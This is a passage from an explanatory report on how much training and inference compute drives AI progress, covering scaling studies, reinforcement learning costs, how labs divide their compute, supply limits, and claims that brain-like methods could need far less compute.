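where y is the score after a correction for guessing and C is training compute. The left side is the log-odds of the score, which has no ceiling. The period term captures progress that all developers share, and the developer term captures a company's own methods and data, its "secret sauce". Whatever remains belongs to the individual model. The estimate of β is 0.79, so ten times the compute would raise a score of 50% to about 69%.

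The table splits two changes into these parts. The first is in the best model in the data, from Llama 2 70B, which scores 30.2%, to GPT-4.5, which scores 84.6%. The second is in the smallest model from a major developer that scores at least 15%, from Google's Flan UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B, which needed a fiftieth of the compute.

| Source of the change in log-odds | Best model | Smallest model above 15% |
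|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer's own methods | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total (rounded separately) | +2.5 | +0.1 |

Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute explains 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier. Progress shared across developers was worth only a 7.5-fold increase in compute between the first and last periods, while the compute of the best model rose about 5,000-fold. Compute accounts for more than 100% of the improvement at the frontier, because GPT-4.5 did worse than its compute, date and developer would predict. Below the frontier, better methods accounted for most of the improvement.

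Developers also differ widely in efficiency. The study estimates that Microsoft gets 60 times as much out of its compute as small developers do, and DeepSeek 2.3 times as much. This is strange given DeepSeek's reputation for efficiency, though its estimate is not clearly different from no advantage. A company can do well on one multiple-choice test by training its models for that kind of question, or by using a stronger model as a teacher, which the study counts as part of the developer's own methods. Even among models from the same developer, those at the 90th percentile are 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th, so much of the "secret sauce" evidently doesn't carry over from one of a company's models to the next.

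The frontier result is weaker than it looks, partly because developers of large closed models rarely publish their compute. Mertens and colleagues instead used estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai. The estimate for GPT-4.5 is about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, eight times Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4. If GPT-4.5 used no more compute than Grok 4, compute's contribution falls from 2.9 to about 2.2, and GPT-4.5 looks less inefficient. When they left out all the models with such estimates, the general pattern held and compute remained the main source of improvement.

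More seriously, a single value of β may not fit both small and large models. When Mertens and colleagues split the major developers' models at the median, ten times the compute added 1.10 to the log-odds for the smaller half and only 0.47 for the larger half. At 0.47, ten times the compute would raise a score of 85% to 90%, compared with about 93% at the average rate. Compute would also account for about two-thirds of the improvement from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5 instead of all of it, and shared progress among the larger models would be worth about 50x instead of 7.5x.

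This may mean that returns to compute are falling faster than a logarithmic trend implies. But each half contains only 61 models, and errors in the estimated compute of large models would make their slope look flatter than it is. Mertens and colleagues found no significant change in β over time. Both this study and Ho and colleagues' scale seem compatible with a compute share of between half and nine-tenths.

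### Whether compute is losing its predictive power

In *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025), Hooker makes a broader case against relying on compute, arguing that the relationship between training compute and performance is uncertain and changing quickly. Her earlier paper, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), questioned whether bigger is always better and whether a model's risks change at some particular amount of compute. Hooker also has a commercial interest in this argument because her company, Adaption Labs, has raised $50 million in seed funding and is investigating other ways for models to learn (Fortune, 2026).

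Hooker's most striking evidence is that small models now beat much larger ones. Dubach recounts in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* that Llama 3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, and that Aya 23 8B beats BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of the parameters. Hooker finds the same trend in two years of submissions to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models.

But the number of parameters is a poor guide to compute. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developer used about 3.5 trillion. Falcon had 22 times as many parameters, but by the formula 6 × N × D it took only about five times as much compute to train. That is still a large saving within a year, but it is catch-up progress, and it doesn't show what a developer would gain from training a larger model with the newer methods.

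Mertens and colleagues took most of their data from the same leaderboard, and their results show why Hooker's impression is reasonable. Across all 809 models, compute explains only 32% of the differences in performance, so in a random pair of models, the one with less compute could easily be better. Compute predicts performance much better across the best models of different years, because their compute differs by a factor of thousands.

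Hooker also argues that scaling laws reliably predict only the loss on the kind of text used in pretraining, and that results on actual tasks are often irregular. This is a sound objection to forecasting any single ability from compute. Beren (2026), drawing on experience training models, warns in *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* that scaling is less simple than people assume. Ho and colleagues' scale removes some of the irregularity by averaging many benchmarks, but a regulator worried about one dangerous ability can't rely on the average.

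Her third argument is that much recent progress came from techniques that add little training compute, such as instruction tuning, distillation and having a model reason step by step. The record since 2024 supports this. On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09, while o1-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released five months earlier, scores 2.16. Epoch AI finds that the frontier on its index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason. A forecast of the frontier based on pretraining compute alone would have missed more than half of that rise.

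The frontier results of 2026 fit the stronger claim, that scaling is dying, much less well. The index is still rising in a straight line, and the leading developers have kept increasing their spending on compute three- or fourfold a year. Moonshot approached the frontier by building the largest open-weight model so far, which would make little sense if larger models no longer performed better. These results don't separate the effect of compute from that of better methods. Hooker also expects future gains to come partly from inference-time compute, so part of her argument is about where developers should use compute, not whether they need it.

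## Following compute from pretraining to other uses

OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5, released in August 2025, than to train its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Until then, each whole-numbered GPT generation had taken roughly a hundred times as much training compute as the one before. The GPT-5 estimate covers only the final training run, which produces the released model. OpenAI's projected spending on all research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, even though, as Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recounts, the smaller training run seemed to confirm headlines that scaling was dead.

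Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the smaller run to a change in where extra compute helped most. Most developers used to put about a hundred times as much compute into pretraining as into post-training. Around September 2024, the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. If pretraining costs $200 million and post-training $2 million, tripling pretraining costs another $400 million, while tripling post-training costs only another $4 million. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the new techniques gave the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining compute, which in this example reduces the total cost from $202 million to $22 million.

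OpenAI could in principle have applied the same techniques to GPT-4.5. That would have taken more training tasks than the company had, and more experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a large model. OpenAI also had little time, because Anthropic's models were beating its own at coding. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI therefore scaled post-training as far as it could on a smaller model.

This saving was temporary. By one estimate, developers could increase this kind of post-training tenfold every four months, so it could grow from a hundredth of pretraining compute to the same amount in eight months. After that, tripling post-training would substantially increase total training compute. Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would take more training compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5.

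That prediction is hard to check because outside estimates of training compute disagree. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 used slightly less training compute than Grok 4, but in Mertens and colleagues' data, it used eight times as much as Grok 4. Confident claims about the size of GPT-6's training run also deserve caution.

The best models are also often not the ones with the most training compute. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute. The largest runs were growing 5x a year, which would compound to more than 50x over the same period. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, one of the larger runs, didn't clearly beat its best competitors.

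### How reinforcement learning uses compute

In pretraining, each token takes about 6 × N operations, where N is the number of active parameters, and the model gets a correction on every token. Reinforcement learning takes more steps. The model first generates many attempts at a task, using about 2 × N operations per token. A program or another model then scores each attempt, for example by running the code it contains. The training software then passes the attempts through the model again, forwards and backwards, and makes the successful ones more likely. This takes another 6 × N operations per token, bringing the total to about 8 × N, plus the compute used for scoring. The only feedback from an attempt of 10,000 tokens may be a single score.

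Suppose that during reinforcement learning, a model with 100 billion active parameters makes 64 attempts at each of 100,000 tasks, and each attempt is 10,000 tokens long. That comes to 6.4 × 10^10 tokens, which take about 5 × 10^22 FLOP. Pretraining the same model on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP, over a hundred times as much. If there were ten times as many tasks and each attempt were ten times as long, reinforcement learning would take 5 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly as much as pretraining.

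Reinforcement learning would probably cost more than pretraining, because a model has to generate tokens one after another, which leaves much of a chip idle. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes that pretraining runs at 15% to 35% of a chip's peak speed and reinforcement learning at considerably less.

### Trading training compute for inference compute

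Reasoning models also use more compute after training because their answers are longer. A developer can therefore reach the same quality with either a large model that answers at once or a smaller one that reasons for longer. The table compares two hypothetical models. The smaller one has about a third as many parameters, but its answers are about thirty times as long (17,000 tokens instead of 550).

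| | Large model, short answers | Smaller model, long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 10 × 10^25 FLOP | 1 × 10^25 FLOP |
| One answer | 10^15 FLOP | 10^16 FLOP |
| A year of answers, at 100 million a day | 4 × 10^25 FLOP | 37 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Total after a year | 14 × 10^25 FLOP | 38 × 10^25 FLOP |

The smaller model saves 9 × 10^25 FLOP in training but uses 9 × 10^15 more on each answer, which cancels the saving after 10 billion answers, or 100 days at 100 million answers a day. Someone who counted only training would report a tenfold fall in compute, although the developer used almost three times as much over the year as it would have with the larger model. At only a million answers a day, the smaller model would still have used about one-seventh as much compute as the larger one after a year.

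The trade also changes who pays, because the developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over all its users, but somebody has to pay for the reasoning in every answer. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) expects rapid growth in inference during deployment to make open-weight models somewhat less important, because anyone who downloads one gets its training for free but still needs the chips to run it. Ord distinguishes inference during deployment from inference inside the laboratory, such as the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning, which is part of the one-off cost of training.

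### What reinforcement learning and longer reasoning buy

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that reinforcement learning is an inefficient use of compute. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he estimates that reinforcement learning compute must increase about 10,000-fold to match the gain from a 100-fold increase in inference compute.

The estimate starts from two graphs that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. They show scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The second slope is about half as steep, so raising the score from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning would take about 10,000 times as much compute, instead of 100 times. Calculating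 from the rounded scores gives about 4,000 times, so the estimate is sensitive to small differences in slope. Ord found similar patterns in the training curve for o3 and in comparisons between later models.

Ord concludes that reinforcement learning produced impressive gains only because developers started with so little of it, and that similarly large increases in its use will soon be impractical. Most later gains from reasoning models would then have to come from ever longer reasoning, which makes each answer orders of magnitude more expensive.

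Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that reinforcement learning helps largely by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs, and that spending more on inference is often the cheaper way to solve a task a model can already manage. But it puts little weight on the 10,000x figure, because OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes of its graphs, the graphs have few points, and better methods can change the slope. In one study of reinforcement learning at much smaller scales, a newer method had more than twice the slope of an older one called GRPO. Doubling the slope would cut Ord's 10,000x to 100x, the same as for inference.

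The essay also argues that high inference costs are unlikely to last. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. GPT-5.2 costs more per token, so the total cost fell about threefold, equivalent to about fivefold a year. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the cost of a given task generally falls 5x to 10x a year. At that rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost between $500 and $2,000 two years later. Benchmark results may overstate how capable the cheaper models are, since distilled models tend to do better on tests than in other work.

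This reply shows that a given ability gets cheaper to use, but not whether the newest abilities need ever more inference compute. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested that by comparing the cost of AI with the cost of human labour on the same tasks, since longer tasks take AI more tokens just as they take people more hours. Across successive frontier models, the ratio of AI cost to human cost at each model's time horizon had not risen. Even with AI spending capped at 1/32 of the human cost, the time horizon doubled about every three months. This is fairly strong evidence against Ord's claim that the frontier has advanced by spending more per hour of human work. The comparison doesn't settle how much could be gained by spending more, which Redwood Research expects might extend the horizon beyond the existing trend.

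### How laboratories divide their compute

AI labs spend most of their research compute on things other than final training runs. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. The rest went to experiments, training data generation, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. Two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Final runs made up 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million over periods of about a year up to 2025.

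A follower should need fewer experiments than a leader because it can copy what works. MiniMax's higher share fits this explanation, but Z.ai's does not. Without its video models, MiniMax's share would also be only about 12%.

The next table adds the compute used to serve users. Its OpenAI rows combine figures from Denain and Wu and from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) with an Epoch AI estimate cited in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years*. The Anthropic rows use figures and estimates from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

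| Company and period | Compute spending | Research, training and internal use | Serving users, including free use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about $7 billion | about 75% | about 25% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $17 billion | about 50% | about 50% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | $2.3 billion | at least 51% | at most 49% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $8.9 billion | at least 66% | at most 34% |

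On these figures, the final training runs for OpenAI's released models took only about 7% of its compute spending in 2024. Research's share of that spending then fell from three-quarters to half, though the amount spent on research nearly doubled. Anthropic's research share rose, so there is no general shift from research to serving users. Anthropic might have served more users with more compute, since its filing describes customer demand that exceeded the compute available.

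All these figures are in dollars. Research probably accounts for a smaller share of operations than of spending, because experiments keep chips less busy than final runs do, as jobs fail and machines sit idle between jobs. "Research" can also include more than training. Anthropic's figure includes the inference compute its own staff use to run Claude.

Before accepting that AI needs less compute, an assessor should therefore count total compute by use: pretraining, later training, experiments and data generation, internal use of models, and serving customers. A fall in one use is evidence that AI needs less compute only if the total also falls. The count should use amounts of compute rather than shares of the total, and should list the compute used to train a distilled model's teacher separately. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*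 proposes that laboratories publish how they allocate compute, which would make the count much easier.

By this test, compute was still growing quickly in 2026. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, reaching the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips. The company has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

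### If compute grows more slowly

Total compute could still grow more slowly in future, but each doubling would be just as useful. On Ho and colleagues' scale of ability, training compute that grows 5x a year accounts for about half of the progress. If it only doubled each year while methods improved as before, it would account for 28%, though each doubling would still add 0.12 units. Overall progress would slow by about a quarter, and by more if better methods depend on larger runs.

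Electricity supply could limit the growth of compute. OpenAI's computing capacity drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, enough for roughly 1.5 million American homes. If it kept tripling each year, it would reach about 51 gigawatts by the end of 2028, enough for 40 million homes. More efficient chips help, but only by about 1.3x a year on OpenAI's figures. Developers can spread a training run over several sites, but this doesn't reduce the total power needed. Political opposition to data centres may also make expansion harder. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* reports that many candidates in the American elections of November 2026 campaigned against data centres, and that their party won both houses of Congress.

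Chip production has its own limits. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which sits next to the processor and feeds it data, and advanced packaging, which joins the two. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* in March 2026, the supply of memory and packaging limited production in 2025, but the supply of processors did not. Some earlier growth also can't be repeated. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) points out that before ChatGPT, chip factories were already making close to 100 million graphics processors a year, mostly for games, and could switch that capacity to AI.

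Spending has grown so fast that money may become a limit too. Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft spent $230 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 118% more than a year earlier. Over the first nine months of the year, their investments equalled 2.3% of American GDP. All except Microsoft now invest more than their operations bring in, so they need outside capital. Analysts expect well over $1 trillion in 2027, but even $1.4 trillion would be only about 50% above the third quarter's annualized rate. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* describes commitments by Anthropic of about $895 billion, nearly seven times its cash and short-term investments.

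Buyers still seem to value additional compute highly, judging by what they pay. Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at well above the price of its long-term contracts. The Dwarkesh Podcast post, an analysis written in two hours, says short-term rental prices have risen over 40% since February 2026, and that Google reportedly pays SpaceX about twice that price for 110,000 GPUs. If compute were becoming less useful, prices should fall. However, prices are weaker evidence of compute's value for research, because much of the demand comes from paying customers.

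A shortage of data would be different, because it could make each unit of compute less useful. Under the Chinchilla recipe, a hundredfold increase in compute needs ten times as much text. A run the size of Grok 4's would need about 40 trillion tokens, and one a hundred times larger would need about 400 trillion. At 5x a year, training runs would grow a hundredfold in under three years, while the supply of good human-written text grows far more slowly. Once that supply runs out, the error due to limited data in the loss formula stays the same, however large the model becomes.

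Developers can repeat text, generate more of it with models, or move compute to reinforcement learning, which needs tasks and ways to score the results instead of text. These may also run short. Epoch AI suggests that post-training growth depends partly on how quickly developers can build new tasks. It lists scarce tasks and scarce text among the reasons training runs might not return to their earlier growth. A developer short of power or chips will pay more for additional compute, but one that has run out of useful text and tasks has less reason to buy it for training.

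## Weighing claims that a new method will need far less compute

People learn from far less text and energy than language models do. The organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a contest in training models on child-sized amounts of text, estimate that children have heard fewer than 100 million words by age 13. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens. A brain runs on about 20 watts, which adds up to about 5,600 kilowatt-hours over 32 years. Training Llama 3 took roughly 18 million kilowatt-hours, assuming each chip drew 700 watts and sustained 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s. If a machine could learn the way a brain does, training might need so little compute that a large stock of AI chips would give little advantage.

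Much of the energy gap comes from the brain's more efficient hardware rather than its learning method. If a brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP/s, it gets about 90 times as many operations out of each joule as those chips did, and needs about 38 times fewer operations in total. Multiplied together, these factors give the roughly 3,300-fold difference in energy. A brain-like method running on ordinary chips would therefore reduce energy use only by a factor of about 38.

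The data gap also shrinks once sensory data is counted. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about 10^14 bytes through the eyes, which is more than all of Llama 3's training text. But much of what a child sees is repetitive, and blind children learn to talk and reason without sight. So people probably learn more than models do from each useful piece of data, but by a smaller factor than the ratio of word counts.

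### Byrnes's brain in a box

Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, makes the boldest version of the claim. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that language models will never be able to found a company and grow it to $1 billion in yearly revenue without human help. Because people can do this, he reasons, some algorithm can too. He expects researchers to find it eventually, and to need "shockingly little compute" once they have it.

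Byrnes's main evidence is the cortex, the brain's outer layer. He describes it as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts out random and has about 100 million repeating units. Its design has to fit in the genome and changed little between chimpanzees and humans, yet it produced farming, science and computers, which evolution could not have prepared it for. Byrnes concludes that intelligence has a fairly simple core that language models lack. Shapira, in *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment*, says Byrnes expects language models to be replaced by a form of actor-critic reinforcement learning, in which one part of the system chooses actions and another judges how good they are.

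Byrnes guesses that a single gaming GPU could train such a system from scratch to human level, with a thousand times less compute than developers were using for language models in 2022. The graphics card in the earlier GPT-4 calculation would need eight years to perform a thousandth of GPT-4's training compute, or 2 × 10^22 FLOP. In practice, he expects researchers to use at least ten H100s and finish in a couple of weeks. Ten H100s running for two weeks at 40% of their peak speed would perform about 5 × 10^21 FLOP, which is 4,000 times less than GPT-4's training compute and 100,000 times less than Grok 4's. He does not defend the guess in the essay, and says it rests largely on his opinions about what the brain computes.

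### A lifetime of brain computing

The usual comparison multiplies the brain's computing speed by the time a person spends learning. A speed of 10^15 FLOP/s over 10^9 seconds (about 32 years) comes to 10^24 FLOP, a twentieth of the compute used to train GPT-4.

The computing speed needed to match the brain is very uncertain. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods. One estimates the compute needed to model neurons and their connections in enough detail to reproduce what the brain does. Another starts with a part whose function computers can already imitate, such as the retina, and scales up to the whole brain. A third uses the brain's energy use and the laws of physics to set an upper limit. Carlsmith found 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s plausible, thought it more likely than not that 10^15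 is enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that matching the brain takes more than 10^21.

| Brain's speed (FLOP/s) | Compute over 32 years (FLOP) | Compared with GPT-4 | Time on one graphics card |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 10^22 | 2,000x less | 4 years |
| 10^15 | 10^24 | 20x less | 400 years |
| 10^17 | 10^26 | 5x more | 40,000 years |
| 10^21 | 10^30 | 50,000x more | 400 million years |

Byrnes's figure of 5 × 10^21 FLOP would correspond to a brain speed of 5 × 10^12 FLOP/s, just below the range that Carlsmith found plausible. Byrnes could still be right, because Carlsmith estimated how much computing would probably be enough, and a more efficient algorithm could need less. Byrnes also thinks a machine could skip much of what people do inefficiently while growing up. But his estimate is optimistic even compared with other estimates based on the brain.

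The middle of the range is already affordable. One commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* estimated the compute of a human lifetime at perhaps 3 × 10^23 FLOP, which cost roughly $200,000 in 2025 and might cost $30,000 in 2030. OpenAI used about that much to train GPT-3 in 2020. If these estimates are right, large laboratories have had enough compute for years but lack the method, so cheaper hardware alone won't produce a brain-like learner.

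### What the comparison leaves out

Carlsmith estimated the compute needed to run a brain-like system, but training usually takes far more. One image classifier he mentions uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify a picture but took about 10^19 to train. A brain learns while it runs, so the lifetime figure covers both running and training, but a machine might need many more lifetimes of practice. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero trained by playing almost five million games of Go against itself, far more than any person could play. The comparison also leaves out memory. According to Carlsmith, the connections in one brain simulation would have taken 10,000 terabytes to store, so the program had to regenerate them at every step.

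Evolution is a larger omission. Ajeya Cotra's report on biological anchors estimated that all nervous systems over evolutionary history performed around 10^41 FLOP, more than 10^14 times the compute of the largest training runs so far. If a newborn's brain is comparable to a model that has already been through most of its training, a human childhood is only the last part of the process and the part that uses the least compute.

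The size of the genome limits this objection. Its three billion base pairs hold about 750 megabytes, far too little to specify the strengths of some 10^14 connections between neurons. Evolution must mostly have passed on a learning algorithm, along with some rough expectations about the world. Those expectations still matter. When Dubey and colleagues (2018) redrew a video game so that ladders, keys and enemies were no longer recognizable, people took far longer to finish it. Some of the apparent efficiency of human learning therefore comes from knowledge people already have, which a machine would also need to acquire.

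Finding the algorithm also takes compute. If it takes a thousand full training runs of 10^24 FLOP, the search uses 10^27 FLOP, twice as much as training Grok 4. At Byrnes's 5 × 10^21 FLOP per run, a thousand runs use only a quarter as much as training GPT-4. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes argues that runs that need little compute would let researchers test ideas much faster than they can with language models. This is right if the method already looks promising in small tests. But the Transformer had only a small advantage over the LSTM in small runs, and the same could be true of a new method.

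None of this shows when a discovery might come. Byrnes guesses it will take 5 to 25 years. He admits that hugely profitable technologies rarely depend on a sudden insight that people could have had much earlier, though he offers wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin as exceptions. Commenters replied that neuroscience is an old field and has not found the brain's core algorithm, and that several rivals to the Transformer match it without clearly beating it. The rivals' similar performance could mean that most gains come from scale whatever the design, or that all these designs share a limit that a different approach would not have.

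### Sutskever and LeCun

In an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and said the field was now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". He said a hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but didn't believe it would transform everything, though he is often quoted as saying that scaling is over. His main complaint was that models generalise dramatically worse than people do.

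He also pointed out that the Transformer's inventors used no more than 64 GPUs in any experiment, and argued that research needs some compute but not necessarily the largest amount anyone has. This is a claim about where the next improvement will come from, and it does not imply that the resulting system will need little compute to train. He still expects "big computers" to be involved.

LeCun is more negative about language models. In September 2026, the French magazine Alliancy quoted him calling them "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to found AMI Labs, which develops world models. These learn to predict what will happen in an abstract description of a scene, without predicting every word or pixel. But video contains enormous amounts of data, so training a world model could take at least as much compute as training a language model. AMI Labs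 raised about $1 billion in its first large funding round, which suggests he doesn't expect a few graphics cards to be enough.

Both men run companies that depend on investors sharing their doubts about scaling, so their confidence is weak evidence on its own. Neither view supports Byrnes's claim about a single GPU. Some researchers who expect a new method think it will need more compute. One commenter on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026) expected that whatever is missing for human-like learning would need more compute in some form, but acknowledged that this might be a failure of imagination.

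### Small models that beat larger ones

The most quoted recent example of a new method that needs little compute is the Tiny Recursive Model, which Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung's AI laboratory in Montreal introduced in *Less is More* (October 2025). It repeatedly applies a two-layer network with only 7 million parameters to improve a draft answer. She tested it on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. The model scored about 45% on the first version and 8% on the harder second version, higher than DeepSeek's R1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro but lower than Grok 4.

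Training for the puzzles took about three days on four H100s, which is at most about 10^21 FLOP. That is a 500,000th of the compute used for Grok 4, and less than even Byrnes predicts for his brain-like system.

But the model can only solve this kind of puzzle. Its training data included the worked examples from the puzzles it was tested on, though not the solutions to those puzzles, and about a thousand recoloured, rotated or otherwise altered copies of each. The designer had supplied much of what a general model has to work out for itself, such as the fact that a rule still holds when the colours change. A commenter on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* made the related point that the test rewards people for what they already know about shapes and space.

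General models overtook the Tiny Recursive Model within months. In February 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, verified that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% on the first version and 77% on the second. Google did not build Gemini 3.1 Pro for these puzzles. The Tiny Recursive Model is still evidence that a good design can replace a huge amount of compute on a narrow problem. It is weak evidence about general ability, because nobody has shown that the design keeps its advantage when the tasks vary widely.

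### The Bitter Lesson

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, described this pattern in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued from 70 years of AI research that general methods that make use of computation prove most effective in the end, by a large margin. In chess, programmers spent years encoding what strong players know, but the program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search. Similar shifts happened in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Each time, building in human knowledge helped at first but later held the field back, while computation kept getting cheaper.

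This record is discouraging for anyone who hopes to avoid the cost of scaling with a clever design, but it is a tendency in a handful of fields, not a law. Sutton gives no formula for how much compute a problem needs or how long a clever method can stay ahead. His examples also come from decades of rapidly falling computing costs, so the pattern could weaken if those costs stopped falling. And the winning methods were new ideas too. The field's move from LSTMs to Transformers changed both the method and the amount of compute, and each made the other more useful.

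The lesson also counts less against Byrnes than it seems to, because the methods that lost out in Sutton's account relied on human knowledge about a particular task, whereas Byrnes expects a general algorithm that learns everything from scratch. Sutton himself doubts that language models are the kind of method his lesson favors, because they learn by imitating human text. His essay does suggest that a brain-like algorithm would improve with more compute.

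### Whether a cheaper method would also improve with more compute

Byrnes expects this too. He says a machine could surpass people in ways such as having more neurons, running faster and merging what many copies have learned. A critic commenting on his essay tried to use AlphaGo Zero to estimate how much compute that would take. Ten times the compute improved its play by roughly two to four standard deviations in human players' ability. On that basis, going from a skilled player (two standard deviations above the median) to one far beyond the best human (seven and a half above) took 30 to 300 times as much compute.

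For AI that matches top human experts, the critic expects each tenfold increase in compute to add only about 1.2 standard deviations. The same improvement would then take nearly 40,000 times as much compute. Starting from Byrnes's 5 × 10^21 FLOP, that is about 2 × 10^26 FLOP, almost half of Grok 4's training compute. So even if human-level AI could be trained in a basement, training AI far beyond that level might take a data centre.

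A general method that needed a thousandth of the compute at every scale would help everyone equally. On the hypothetical test from the first section, where each doubling adds 5 points, a developer with 100 units and the leader would both gain about 50 points, so the gap between them would stay the same. The leader would gain more if the saving grew with scale, as it did for the largest past improvements. Small developers would catch up permanently only if the method's results stopped improving at some level.

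Running the system would also take chips. If one GPU could do the work of a skilled person, a company with a million GPUs could do the work of a million such people, and each GPU would be worth roughly what one of them earns. Compute would then matter less for training a human-level system, but buyers would want far more of it.

Byrnes replies that the leaders may not have time to use their advantage. He thinks the new method could go from seeming irrelevant to producing superintelligence (AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in nearly every field) within two years and with at most 30 person-years of research. This might even happen in a single training run. A small group could then reach superintelligence before anyone with a data centre noticed.

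The critic finds this unlikely because a weaker and less efficient version should come first. If the early version needs a thousand times as much compute as a brain, those with the biggest clusters will make it useful first, more than a year before it fits on a gaming GPU. Developers could also combine it with existing language models. Byrnes replies that a slow transition needs some obstacle that takes a long time to remove, and he can't see what it would be. Language models are a reason to doubt him, because they took years to develop even though the critic thinks a 30-page guide could explain much of how they work.

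For regulation, the minimum compute needed to train a dangerous model matters more than who has the best model. If a human lifetime of learning takes 10^24 FLOP, it would fall exactly at the cap in the proposed international agreement described earlier, and Byrnes's training run would use 200 times less than the cap. He expects tens of thousands of people and organisations to be able to train the new kind of system once they know how, so he thinks monitoring large data centres would help only slightly. Barnett also warns that a dramatically more efficient method could make training thresholds obsolete, which he classes as almost impossible to reverse. He calls the possibility speculative, and sees a spectrum between ordinary progress and a completely new method. Regulators could lower a threshold if compute needs fell gradually, but a sudden thousandfold drop would leave them little time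 to do so.

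## Comparing AI chips with other processors

Training on gaming cards instead of AI chips changes how many processors the developer has to buy, how much electricity they use and how long they wait for data. In 2024, gaming cards offered far more arithmetic per dollar than AI chips, but by late 2026 that advantage had disappeared. Ordinary processors are further behind. GPT-4 took nearly 700 times as much compute as the largest well-documented language model trained on them.

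### What a processor needs for training

Training consists mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers, called matrices. The numbers do not need to be very precise, so AI chips mostly use 16 or 8 bits per number instead of the 32 or 64 usual in scientific computing. Using fewer bits makes the arithmetic faster and reduces the amount of data to move. Nvidia says its Tensor Cores, the units that do this work, multiply whole small matrices in a single instruction instead of one element at a time.

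Memory size determines how much of a model fits on one processor. At 16 bytes per parameter, training the largest Llama 3 takes about 6.5 terabytes, not counting the intermediate results of the forward pass. Memory bandwidth is the speed at which that memory supplies data to the arithmetic units. It can limit a training run, as can the interconnect between processors. *Transformative AI and Compute* points out that the arithmetic units in modern computers often wait for data.

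Developers also need software that divides a model among thousands of processors, keeps them synchronized and recovers when one fails. Without it, even a processor with a high rated speed is of little use for a large training run.

### A gaming card against an AI chip

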